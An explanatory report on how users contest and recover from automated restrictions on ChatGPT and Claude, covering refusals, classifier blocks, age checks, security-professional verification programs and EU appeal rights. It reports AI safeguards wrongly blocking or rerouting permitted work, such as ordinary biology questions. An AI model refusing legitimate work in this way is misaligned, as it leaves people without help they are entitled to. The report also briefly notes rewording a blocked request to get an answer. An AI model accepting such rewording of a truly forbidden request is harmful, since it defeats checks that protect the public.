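# Appeal and recovery after an automated AI restriction

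## What gets restricted, and the ways back

AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude limit what people can do with them, often automatically. A model may decline a task, or a separate program may stop a request before the model answers it. An estimate of the user's age may switch on limits meant for teenagers. The operator, the company that runs the service, may close the account. Here, "restriction" means any such automated limit, from one refused request to a closed account. Automated systems make mistakes, so operators provide ways for people to get access back.

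A hypothetical security engineer at a small firm uses OpenAI's coding tools. She suspects a flaw in her firm's login page and asks for an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to find out whether it is real. She gets a message that the system has stopped the request. She rewords it and gets an answer, with a notice that a fallback model wrote it. She keeps testing all week, and on Friday OpenAI suspends her account. OpenAI describes both kinds of message in its advice to security professionals and lists temporary suspension among the penalties for breaking its rules.

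On OpenAI's community forum, a developer posting as xiehysh reported in *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* that they had lost a paid ChatGPT account on June 21, 2026 for alleged "Cyber Abuse". The developer said the team had only been scanning its own app for weaknesses, and that OpenAI had rejected an appeal and called the decision final. A staff member then found the support case and moved the discussion there. The public thread has only the developer's side and ends without an outcome.

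### From one refused request to a closed account

The narrowest restriction is a refusal, in which the model replies but declines to help. The person loses only that answer. The model refuses based on how it interprets the content of the request. It may refuse because the request looks harmful, or because the request is too ambiguous, as the engineer's is to anyone who cannot tell whose login page she means to attack.

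A block comes from a separate automated system, usually a classifier, which is a smaller AI model trained to sort requests into allowed and disallowed. It stops the request or its answer regardless of what the main model would have said. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, from Claude's maker Anthropic, explains how this works on Fable, the company's strongest line of publicly available models. Classifiers check every request and everything else the model takes in, including files, web search results and stored memories. A document that somebody else wrote can therefore set off a block. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers pay for a blocked biology request even if they get no output, because Anthropic measures few false positives in that category.

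Rerouting is a milder restriction, in which the operator sends the request to a less capable model and the person still gets an answer. Anthropic currently sends flagged biology requests from Fable to Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking to the older Opus 4.8. The loss may be slight for a casual question, but a professional biologist loses the capability that made Fable attractive, and Anthropic currently advises against using Fable for such work. The filters have also caught trivial questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was sent to the weaker model soon after Fable 5 launched in June 2026. The same question later got a normal response.

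Rerouting can also apply to an account instead of a single request. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes an early version, in which the company rerouted suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. Affected users could regain access to the newer model by joining a program that checked their identity. OpenAI said it planned to move to request-by-request checks in most cases.

Some restrictions depend on how old the user seems to be. The signals listed in OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* include the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. An adult whom the system takes for a teenager keeps the account but loses some features and some content, such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay, even if they entered an adult date of birth at sign-up. Because Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, it disables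 accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor, according to its *Age assurance on Claude*. An adult misjudged this way loses the whole account but gets it back by passing an age check.

A warning takes nothing away at first, but OpenAI may close an account if violations continue after one. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists past violations among the factors the company weighs when it chooses a penalty, so a mistaken warning that goes unchallenged may lead to a harsher penalty later.

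A suspension temporarily removes an account, often because of a pattern of use that no single message would reveal. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the company looks for signs of danger that emerge over a long conversation or across several. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, developers who build on its models can temporarily lose access to a model once suspicious activity passes a set threshold. If a developer's organization does not label its users individually, OpenAI may cut off the entire organization, including people who did nothing suspicious.

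Some triggers have nothing to do with what the user asked. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a 'Suspicious Activity Alert?'* says that logins from unexpected places, sudden spikes in activity or too many simultaneous sessions can prompt an alert. These alerts may limit features, but they do not necessarily indicate wrongdoing. Anthropic asks some users to verify their payment method when they log in, and it lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban.

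Permanently closing an account is the broadest restriction. OpenAI reserves it for policy violations and repeated misuse. After a serious offense, the company may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. A closed account may hold months of work. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, but it may limit what they can retrieve, depending on the violation.

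### Why it matters whether the model or a separate system said no

A refusal by the model and a block by a classifier can look the same to an engineer. Anthropic's API, for example, labels both "refusal". *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, describes a separate field that names the category of a classifier block. App users see at most a notice, and have to work out from its wording what happened.

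Yet the difference affects what she should do next. Suppose she adds that the login page belongs to her firm and that she has permission to test it. If the model refused, her explanation goes to that same model, which can take it into account in its next answer.

If a classifier blocked the request, the explanation may have no effect. The classifier scans the whole conversation, which includes both her explanation and the original request, and the original request can trigger the block again. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that resubmitting the same request to the same model produces another block. Her permission may also be irrelevant to the rules behind the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes training the company's biology classifier on written rules that separate allowed content from safeguarded content. A question about growing a virus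 has the same content whether a vaccine researcher or an impostor sends it.

When Claude switches to a weaker model in the middle of a conversation, that model stays on until the user changes it back. Anything the user types in the meantime, including an explanation of the request, goes to a model that had no part in the decision. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before retrying, which changes the text that set off the classifier.

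Proof of identity or profession can change what the separate blocking system restricts, which an explanation cannot do. For example, OpenAI's Daybreak program reduces automatic blocks for approved security professionals. OpenAI notes that the model can still refuse requests. An approved engineer may therefore still have to explain her request.

### Four ways back

The quickest way back is clarification, where the user explains their purpose or context without proof. It is free and takes seconds. But anyone can type the same explanation, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

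Verification means giving the operator, or a contractor working for it, proof of age, identity, organization or profession. An adult in ChatGPT's teen mode can submit a selfie or a government ID. A security professional who applies to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has to describe the work and establish who is doing it. Providing proof means giving up some privacy. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that many misclassified adults were bothered by having to hand over more personal details to correct somebody else's mistake. Verification can also fail because of problems such as blurry photos and expired documents, which Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* mentions. Sometimes the operator does not hold the record that needs correcting. In certain US states, app stores now send Claude's mobile app information about whether a user is a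 minor. Anthropic cannot change that information and sends users to the store's support team.

An appeal asks the operator to review a past decision on the ground that it was wrong. In a full human review, a person who can see the record and change the outcome decides the case again. Reaching a person is not enough if that person cannot change the outcome. OpenAI's support staff, for example, can help with a broken verification page but cannot override a verification decision.

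The remaining way back is to go outside the company, to a regulator, an independent dispute body or a court. This is the only route where someone other than the operator decides. Whether it is available depends on the law where the person lives and on the kind of restriction.

People often confuse an appeal with a reapplication, which is a new request for access after a denial, usually with better evidence or in a changed situation. In an appeal, the engineer argues that OpenAI misjudged tests she was entitled to run, but she can reapply without making that argument and submit, say, a letter from her employer. OpenAI undertakes to reverse its action if an appeal succeeds, whereas a reapplication has to meet the requirements in force at the time.

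Operators do not always match the route to the problem. OpenAI found a technical fault in its own verification process for Daybreak Blue, one of the program's tiers, and withdrew access from the affected accounts. It called this its own error and apologized, but told those users to reapply under current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. Appeals can also do more than correct errors, since OpenAI may consider new information when it reviews them. A granted appeal may therefore mean that the first decision was careless, or that it was reasonable until better evidence turned up.

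### Two kinds of error

A wrongful restriction, which statisticians would call a false positive, falls on someone who had not broken the rule or did not fit the category. A wrongful restoration gives access back to someone who should have stayed restricted. People who are wrongly restricted have good reason to complain, but a wrongful restoration may go unnoticed until the person does harm, and possibly even after that.

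A reviewer who works from the same record as the original system can usually reduce wrongful restrictions only by wrongly restoring more accounts, and vice versa. If an intruder copies the engineer's request and explanation word for word, and the record contains nothing else, any rule that restores her account also restores the intruder's. The reviewer needs more information to tell them apart.

| Change at the review stage | Wrongful restrictions left standing | Wrongful restorations |
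|---|---|---|
| Same record, stricter standard for restoring access | More | Fewer |
| Same record, more benefit of the doubt | Fewer | More |
| Same standard, reliable new information | Fewer | Fewer |

Operators face the same choice when they set the original restriction, and some say openly which error they prefer. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it defaults to the under-18 experience, and adults must prove their age to leave it. The opposite mistake also happens, and OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* includes instructions for teenagers whose protections are about to end too soon.

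Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic also checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests (those that could serve good or bad ends). The classifier therefore seems to have become more accurate, not just more lenient. However, the 85% figure covers all biology rerouting, justified or not, so it doesn't measure the fall in wrongful restrictions.

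Whether new information is useful depends on the restriction. A genuine passport is almost conclusive evidence of whether someone is 18. It helps the engineer much less, because her name does not show that she has permission to attack a particular login page. Evidence that the firm owns the page would help more, provided the reviewer can check it.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Operators' published procedures show which appeal and recovery routes exist and what a person has to submit, but they are weak evidence of how often those routes work. Laws and court rulings establish what people can demand, which may be more than they get in practice.

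The main figures from appeal records are the appeal rate (appeals filed divided by restrictions imposed) and the overturn rate (appeals granted divided by appeals filed). Neither measures how often the original decisions were wrong, because people who appeal may differ from those who give up. Social media companies have published such figures for longer than AI companies have, but removing a post differs enough from blocking a request that the social media figures are only a rough guide.

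Individual incidents, like the case on OpenAI's forum, can show where a process breaks down, but often from only one side, and they can't show how often it happens. Experiments on AI models are better for isolating causes, because a researcher can add one sentence of explanation to a request and measure how the answer changes. But if an experiment leaves out the classifiers that surround a commercial model, its results apply to refusals and may not apply to blocks. Studies of reviewers can measure how often people or AI systems correct a mistake, as long as the researchers know the right answer in each case. Researchers can also use mathematical models to calculate what would follow from assumed error rates and delays, but the conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions.

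## What operators' published procedures offer

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish instructions for people who have lost access. The outcome may differ from what the companies promise.

### Appealing to OpenAI

An appeal at OpenAI normally starts from the email giving notice of a warning, suspension or closure. Each notice has its own appeal link, and somebody who has received several has to use the link for the decision they want reviewed. If the security engineer got a warning and then a suspension, and appealed only the suspension, the warning might stay on her record. OpenAI doesn't explain whether winning one appeal clears the other decision.

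People who can't find the email may have other options, depending on the type of restriction. OpenAI has one web form for warnings and another for closures, and anyone who lost an account without getting an email can contact Support. For a temporary suspension, OpenAI points only to the link in the email. The support address it gives suspended users is for matters such as refunds and cancellations. A more general OpenAI page lists an email address for appeals to the trust and safety team, which might help a suspended user who has lost the notice.

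OpenAI asks people appealing a warning or closure for their user ID, their organization ID if they have one, and an explanation of what they were doing and why the decision was a mistake. If they think someone else got into their account, OpenAI also asks for the dates of the suspected break-in and the steps they have taken since. For each charge they don't recognize, it asks for the date, the amount, the card's brand and last four digits, the issuing bank and the billing postal code.

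A user whose account was hijacked therefore knows exactly what to send. The engineer, whose own requests led to the restriction, gets no indication of whether a letter from her employer would help. If she can no longer open the conversations, she may also have to describe a week of tests from memory.

OpenAI says it "may" notify the user of its reasons and "may" reassess the decision if the user objects. It firmly promises only to reverse its action if the appeal succeeds. It sets no deadline and doesn't say who decides. Local law may entitle some users to more. OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process.

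When an automated system flags a conversation for violence, trained OpenAI staff assess it in context, including the surrounding messages and any pattern over time, and OpenAI revokes access if they find a serious enough offense. An appeal is therefore a second review of a decision a person has already made. OpenAI says it reviews these appeals "to confirm the outcome," which is an odd way to describe a process that should be able to overturn it. That phrase is weak evidence of how reviewers behave, but OpenAI doesn't commit to using a different reviewer for the appeal or to looking at anything new.

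OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. When there is evidence of ongoing child abuse, its staff compile additional reports for the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. OpenAI's appeal instructions cover only the account and don't explain how to correct a report that has already been sent.

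The instructions also leave open whether a rejected user can appeal again. In *My account was permanently deactivated after a single blocked search*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user says that OpenAI rejected a brief appeal within minutes and ruled out any more, and that support then repeatedly sent them back to the same appeal link. The post doesn't include OpenAI's side, so readers can't tell from it whether the ban was wrong. But if the user quoted the rejection email accurately, at least some account closures can be appealed only once, so a hasty appeal uses up the user's only chance.

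Developers who use the API, which lets other software use the models, get a clearer timetable. When suspicious security work passes OpenAI's threshold, requests to the affected models fail with the error code "cyber_policy." OpenAI refers to a seven-day period and tells developers who want access back sooner to contact Support. The restriction appears to expire by itself, so an appeal that takes eight days would not restore access any sooner, and OpenAI gives no target for how quickly it answers appeals. When OpenAI restricts a single end user instead of the developer's whole organization, it conducts a human review and issues warnings first.

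Someone with a single blocked request has no formal appeal. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests trying again with a narrower request that leaves out unnecessary exploit details or laboratory procedures, but warns that new wording alone doesn't make a forbidden request acceptable. Users can send feedback for improving the system with a thumbs-down button. If the system keeps blocking a clearly harmless or authorized request, they can report it to support. OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description with sensitive details removed.

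### Appealing to Anthropic

A banned user reaches Anthropic's appeal form by signing in to claude.ai with the banned account. The form is on the same screen as the options to export data or delete the account. Someone who has deleted the ban notice can still find the form, which is an advantage over an emailed link.

The appeal goes to Anthropic's Safeguards team, which "can further investigate" the ban. Anthropic doesn't list what the user should send, and it sets no deadline. According to a notice on the page, replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch and a rise in email. The user can export data in the meantime, but Anthropic doesn't mention any other access.

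Anthropic sometimes puts an entire organization on hold because of unusual activity, even though a member's own account is in good standing. When that member logs in, a screen lists each organization on hold with a button marked "Request a review." The member can request a review without explaining anything, which is convenient, but the reviewer may have little information beyond the activity that caused the hold.

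Users can contest a warning by emailing their account information and details of the situation. For API customers, Anthropic bases warnings on the level of violations across the whole account. A developer who builds an app on Claude may therefore have to explain prompts written by hundreds of people they don't know.

Anthropic handles failed identity checks separately from ordinary appeals. Users can try the check more than once, and if they still fail, they can use a contact form to ask someone to review the problem. If Anthropic bans an account after a successful check, the user appeals through the ordinary form.

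### Proving your age

ChatGPT's estimate of a user's age can change over time, so OpenAI may switch an adult to the version for teenagers even after a year of normal use. OpenAI then sends the user an email and shows a prompt in the app. The account keeps working with teen limits, and the user can verify their age later but doesn't have to. Some users get a separate notice that requires verification by a deadline, and OpenAI may disable their accounts until they comply.

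The check goes through Persona, an outside identity company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID or both. It reads the date of birth on the ID and compares the photo with the selfie. Users may cover the ID number, but their name, date of birth and photo have to be visible. People who can't take a selfie can use an ID instead.

OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate from Persona, but not the ID or selfie, which Persona deletes within seven days of verification. This is more information than the yes or no that TechRadar reported in early 2026. After verification, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

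OpenAI promised in its announcement, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), that adults wrongly placed in teen mode would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. Its current instructions, however, let adults verify their age at any time only if an updated prediction moved them into teen mode. Others have to check whether their account offers the option, and a bug in the mobile apps currently shows it to people who can't use it.

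Persona's age check can also be wrong. If it indicates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT may keep the teen limits. OpenAI's page on age prediction describes no appeal against that result and gives only an email address for questions and objections. A 19-year-old who looks young would presumably be more likely to pass with a passport than with a selfie.

Neither the announcement nor the help page gives an error rate. TechRadar reported complaints from adults stuck in teen mode, but didn't estimate how many there were. Even an accurate system could misclassify many adults. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that teenagers hold 100,000 of a million accounts, and that the system catches 90% of them while misjudging 2% of adults. It would put 90,000 teenagers and 18,000 adults in teen mode, so one in six accounts there would belong to an adult.

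The same mistake is more serious on Claude because it disables the account. Anthropic emails the user a link to an age check by Yoti, another outside company. The user can't work in Claude until they have solved the problem, which a misjudged ChatGPT user can put off for a month.

### OpenAI's program for security professionals

OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex was its most capable model for security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code," which could come from someone who plans to fix the software or someone who plans to break into it. OpenAI therefore decided to check the person making the request.

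At that stage, users whose requests went to the weaker GPT-5.2 by mistake could also report the error through a feedback command, but OpenAI didn't promise to reply. Some users may not have known about the switch, because at first only a test version of the company's command-line coding tool notified users of it. OpenAI said it wanted very few people to need the program.

OpenAI has since added login requirements for individual members of its trusted cyber access program. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* set June 1 as the date for individual members using the most permissive models to turn on a stricter form of login. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that members would also need a login credential held in hardware by September 1. OpenAI now gives October 1 as the date by which existing individual members had to meet the requirements.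 Biometric Update reported that members who did not meet them would keep ChatGPT but return to standard model access.

The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's line of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking whether reported flaws are real. Daybreak Red covers advanced work such as authorized attacks to test a system, and includes specialized models. OpenAI introduced the tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, where it acknowledged that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work" and presented Blue as the remedy.

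OpenAI lists which models refuse less often for approved users. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and several older models, but only Red does so on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Individuals can't apply for Red, so a freelance researcher can pass every check open to them and still face the standard safeguards on those two models.

OpenAI requires individual applicants to complete a checklist. They need a paid plan and two secure ways to sign in, at least one of them a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. They can start the identity check only after meeting these requirements, and they then choose the key they will use for Daybreak. Completing the checklist doesn't guarantee approval.

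Users who join to escape mistaken blocks take on some risk of a lockout that no appeal can fix, because the security setup switches off passwords, login codes sent by email or text, and ordinary email recovery. A user who loses every sign-in method has to enter a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours. If the recovery keys are gone too, Support can't restore access, and the user may lose the account permanently.

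The engineer may not be able to apply as an individual. OpenAI doesn't offer the required login setup on accounts that a company manages centrally or on accounts tied to an internet domain that a company has claimed. If her firm manages her account or has claimed its domain, the firm will have to apply for her.

Approval also has no effect until someone turns Daybreak on. In a company, an administrator has to enable it, and users of the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, then have to turn on a setting that is off by default. Some apparent false positives must occur because that setting is off. OpenAI tells approved users to check the settings, the workspace and the model before they contact Support.

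If everything is in order and the system still blocks legitimate work, OpenAI asks for the exact message, the request ID, the time, a redacted description of the task, and whether the user owns the system or has permission to test it. It also tells users not to send exploit targets or confidential third-party data unless it requests them. This is sensible advice for a support inbox, but it means the engineer's first report will leave out the address of the login page, which a reviewer would need to confirm that the page belongs to her firm.

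A failed application is harder to contest. Support staff can't override the decision or tell the applicant which check failed. If the system offers another attempt, the applicant has to guess what to change.

Members can also lose Daybreak approval without any misuse, for instance by turning off the required login setup or removing their only qualifying key. They keep their chats and ordinary ChatGPT access, but correcting the setting doesn't restore Daybreak. They have to verify their identity again and go through another review, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI directed Daybreak Blue users affected by its own verification error to roughly the same process.

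### Anthropic's program for security professionals

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which predates the change, gives a target of two business days for deciding applications. Anthropic raised the target to seven business days when it introduced three tiers in October, and now has a different target for each tier. In the table, penetration testing means breaking into a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

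| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | None |

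Anthropic is much more specific than OpenAI about the evidence it requires. For Defense Access, an individual needs a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both must describe their security work, and organizations must attest to precautions such as replacing, at least every seven days, the keys their software uses to reach Claude. On December 15, 2026, Anthropic will stop allowing these long-lived keys for Defense Access and require logins that resist phishing.

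An in-house team that wants Red Team Access has to show that its organization has a serious security program. It can do this with the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a current certificate or audit report under a recognized standard, or a bug bounty program (which pays outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. The team also has to name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. It also needs professional certifications, public research or a redacted report of an earlier test.

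Firms that sell security testing can instead use one credential in their own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly cataloged flaw. Smaller firms without one need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers and proof of recent client work. Specialized applicants must show they have authority to test critical systems and explain what Red Team Access won't let them do. Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

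Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This preference makes impersonation harder, because an intruder can't easily add a name to a certification directory. However, Anthropic relies on the applicant's own confirmation that they have permission to test a particular system.

The engineer might not qualify for Red Team Access. If her small firm has no annual report, certificate, audit or bounty program, it doesn't match any of the situations Anthropic lists for that access. The lighter requirements for small companies apply only to those that sell testing. She could still get Defense Access, which would let her confirm that a vulnerability exists but not develop exploits.

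While Anthropic reviews an application for a higher tier, applicants who already qualify for a lower tier get that one. Those it turns down keep any tier they already have and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic recommends reapplying if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. Applicants can't edit or withdraw a submitted application, so someone who chooses "individual" instead of "business" by mistake could be rejected and have to wait seven days to reapply.

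Better evidence won't overturn every rejection. In early October, Anthropic listed factors that could count against an organization, including the legal environment where it operates, the risk that someone could compel it to share access, and having mainly military, intelligence or police agencies as customers. A company rejected because of its customers gains little by submitting another certificate. The current page no longer has this list, so applicants may find it harder to judge whether reapplying is worthwhile.

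Most approved members have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, and the company may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Organizations using Anthropic's developer console can also lose access if they have more than 75 users for Red Team Access or 25 for Specialized Access. Going over the limit cuts off every workspace, but removing the extra users restores access without an appeal.

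Anthropic prohibits some activity in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The program also doesn't change safeguards in other fields, so a member working on hospital software could still trigger the biology classifier.

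The way to report a suspected false positive has become harder to find. Before October, the program's page had an "Appeals" section, where Anthropic said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly." The section offered a form for applicants who had been wrongly declined and for approved users who were still being blocked.

Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that its recipient posted online in September, gave approved users more detail. They first had to confirm that they were using the approved organization and that the program could cover the activity. They could then submit the details through an escalation form, and a team would "review the specific block." This was close to an appeal against a single automated decision, which neither company otherwise offers so plainly.

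Anthropic still warns on its current page that approved users may be blocked by mistake. It advises them to ask an administrator whether access is on, check the workspace and make sure the work fits the tier. The page has no appeal section and no form for false positives. New members may still receive a link to the form by email, as they did in September, but someone deciding whether to apply wouldn't know the form exists.

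### The routes side by side

Both companies' procedures are most specific when the user has to prove something, such as an age or a professional credential, and least specific when the company has to reconsider its own judgment. In the comparison below, "not stated" means the operator's instructions for that route don't cover the point.

| Route | Reason given | Evidence accepted | Stated time | Interim access | Who decides | Second review |
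|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: warning or closure | In the notice | Account details and an explanation | Not stated | Normal after a warning, none stated after closure | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI: temporary suspension | In the notice | Not stated | Not stated | Limited | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI: API limit over security work | Error code | Not stated | Seven-day limit, no target for appeals | Models outside the limit | Not stated; requests go to Support | Not stated |
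| OpenAI: ChatGPT teen limits | Email and prompt | Selfie, ID or both | "A short time" after a successful check | Account with teen limits | Persona checks, OpenAI applies the result | Not stated |
| OpenAI: Daybreak verification | No details of failed checks | Identity check and security key for individuals | Not stated | Ordinary ChatGPT access | OpenAI; Support can't override | Another attempt, if the system offers one |
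| Anthropic: account ban | Not stated | Not stated | None; delays acknowledged | Data export, sometimes limited | Safeguards team | Not stated |
| Anthropic: organization on hold | Notice at login | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Safeguards team | Not stated |
| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Not stated | ID or business records, plus credentials for higher tiers | Two days or two weeks; none for Specialized Access | General models and any approved tier | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized Access | No appeal listed; reapplication after seven days |

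## What the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic rarely give a deadline for answering an appeal. European law fills some of the gaps in their appeal processes. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates companies that carry or store other people's information online, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the decisions computers can make about people without human involvement. EU lawmakers finished both before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a banned user's rights often depend on how a chatbot fits categories designed for older services.

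### Rights under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 17 of the DSA, as published by the Council of the EU, a company that closes an account because of something the user submitted must explain why by the day the closure takes effect. It must state the facts it relied on, identify the rule, explain how the user broke it, disclose any use of automation and list the ways to challenge the decision. A label such as "Cyber Abuse" would probably not be enough on its own, because the explanation must be specific enough for the user to contest it.

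The article covers only restrictions imposed because of illegal content or information that breaks the company's terms. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager, or someone who logs in from an unusual place, probably can't rely on the article because neither has submitted anything forbidden.

Article 20 adds a right to complain online, free of charge, for at least six months after the user learns of the decision. If the complaint shows that the user broke no rule, or that their conduct didn't justify the penalty, the company must reverse the decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the answers to complaints, and the company can't automate them entirely. Article 20 requires "timely" handling but sets no deadline.

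Users can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified under Article 21. This costs them little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases. If the user wins, the company pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't owe the company anything unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The company must take part in good faith but isn't bound by the decision. Users can go to court at any stage.

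Article 23 requires a platform to temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently files manifestly unfounded ones, but only after a warning. The platform has to consider how many unfounded complaints the person filed, what share of their complaints these made up, how serious the misuse was and what the person intended. One badly argued appeal wouldn't meet that test. The same article requires platforms to warn and then temporarily suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content.

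Lawmakers have not amended these provisions since adopting them. The official consolidated text in German, the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2022/2065 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2022), lists only two corrections.

### Which parts of a chatbot the DSA covers

The right to reasons applies to "hosting" services, which store information at a user's request. The rights to complain and to use a dispute body apply only to "online platforms," which also spread that information to the public, and small companies are mostly exempt from these two requirements. A chatbot that saves private conversations is arguably a host, but it doesn't spread those conversations to the public. Some related features are public, though. OpenAI runs a store for custom chatbots called GPTs, and its listed penalties include removing a GPT from the store, disabling the link to a shared conversation and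 deleting forum posts.

| What the user loses | Likely DSA category | Right to reasons | Right to complain and use a dispute body |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public GPT, shared link or forum post | Online platform | Yes | Yes |
| Private, saved conversations | Arguably hosting | Arguable | Probably not |
| Web search | Search engine | Not from that category alone | Not from that category alone |
| One answer, because the model refused | Probably none | Probably not | Probably not |

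Closing an account takes away all of these at once, and the definitions don't settle whether Article 20 then applies. The user can argue that Article 20 expressly covers account closures and that they have lost access to a platform. The company can reply that it banned the user for a private prompt, which was never on the platform part of the service.

The companies' own reports don't resolve this either. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers the ordinary chat interface, search, GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora, but allows users to challenge only "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is narrower, treating only "some aspects" of Claude.ai as covered by the law. The overview doesn't list them, so a banned user can't tell from it whether the ban is covered.

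On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to receive this designation, Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Anthropic reported EU user numbers well below the threshold for the six months to October 2025.

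The European Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations. These mostly concern risks to society, such as harm to minors or elections. The policy specialists Vermeulen and Lemoine point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that most people use ChatGPT through its chat function, which doesn't necessarily search the web. They say it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate that function separately, though OpenAI may have to assess the function's risks as a system related to search.

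The designation does little for someone with a closed account. It doesn't turn a search engine into an online platform, so it doesn't extend Articles 20 and 21 to more services. It does make it easier for users to learn their rights, because the largest services must publish a short summary of their terms, including the available remedies, and provide the full terms in the official languages of every EU country where they operate.

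Article 12 of the DSA provides a more basic right that may be more useful. It requires every service under the DSA to offer users a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI designates an AI chat interface for this and also lists a phone number with an American toll-free prefix. Anthropic uses the chat tool on its support site. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that the social network X had breached both Article 12 and the duty to give reasons. The researcher Danny Mekić had sued X after it quietly limited the visibility of his account.

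### When software decides alone

The GDPR applies whether or not a service is a platform. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can automate such a decision if it's necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on contract or consent, it has to let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

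Article 12 of the GDPR also gives the company one month to report what it has done about such a request, or up to three if the request is complex. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions this deadline in its appeal instructions.

The main obstacle is showing that the effect was serious enough. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 give canceling a contract as an example of a legal effect, which helps a paying subscriber. They describe other significant effects as those that last, exclude people, or seriously alter their circumstances or choices, such as the refusal of a loan or a job. A single blocked question would hardly qualify. Teen mode is a harder case because the loss is partial and usually easy to reverse. In a second ruling on Mekić's case, the Amsterdam court accepted that X's restriction affected him significantly, partly because he used the account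 for work. A freelancer who relies on Claude could make a similar argument.

Companies can't always avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between two organizations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman, and a lender then turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

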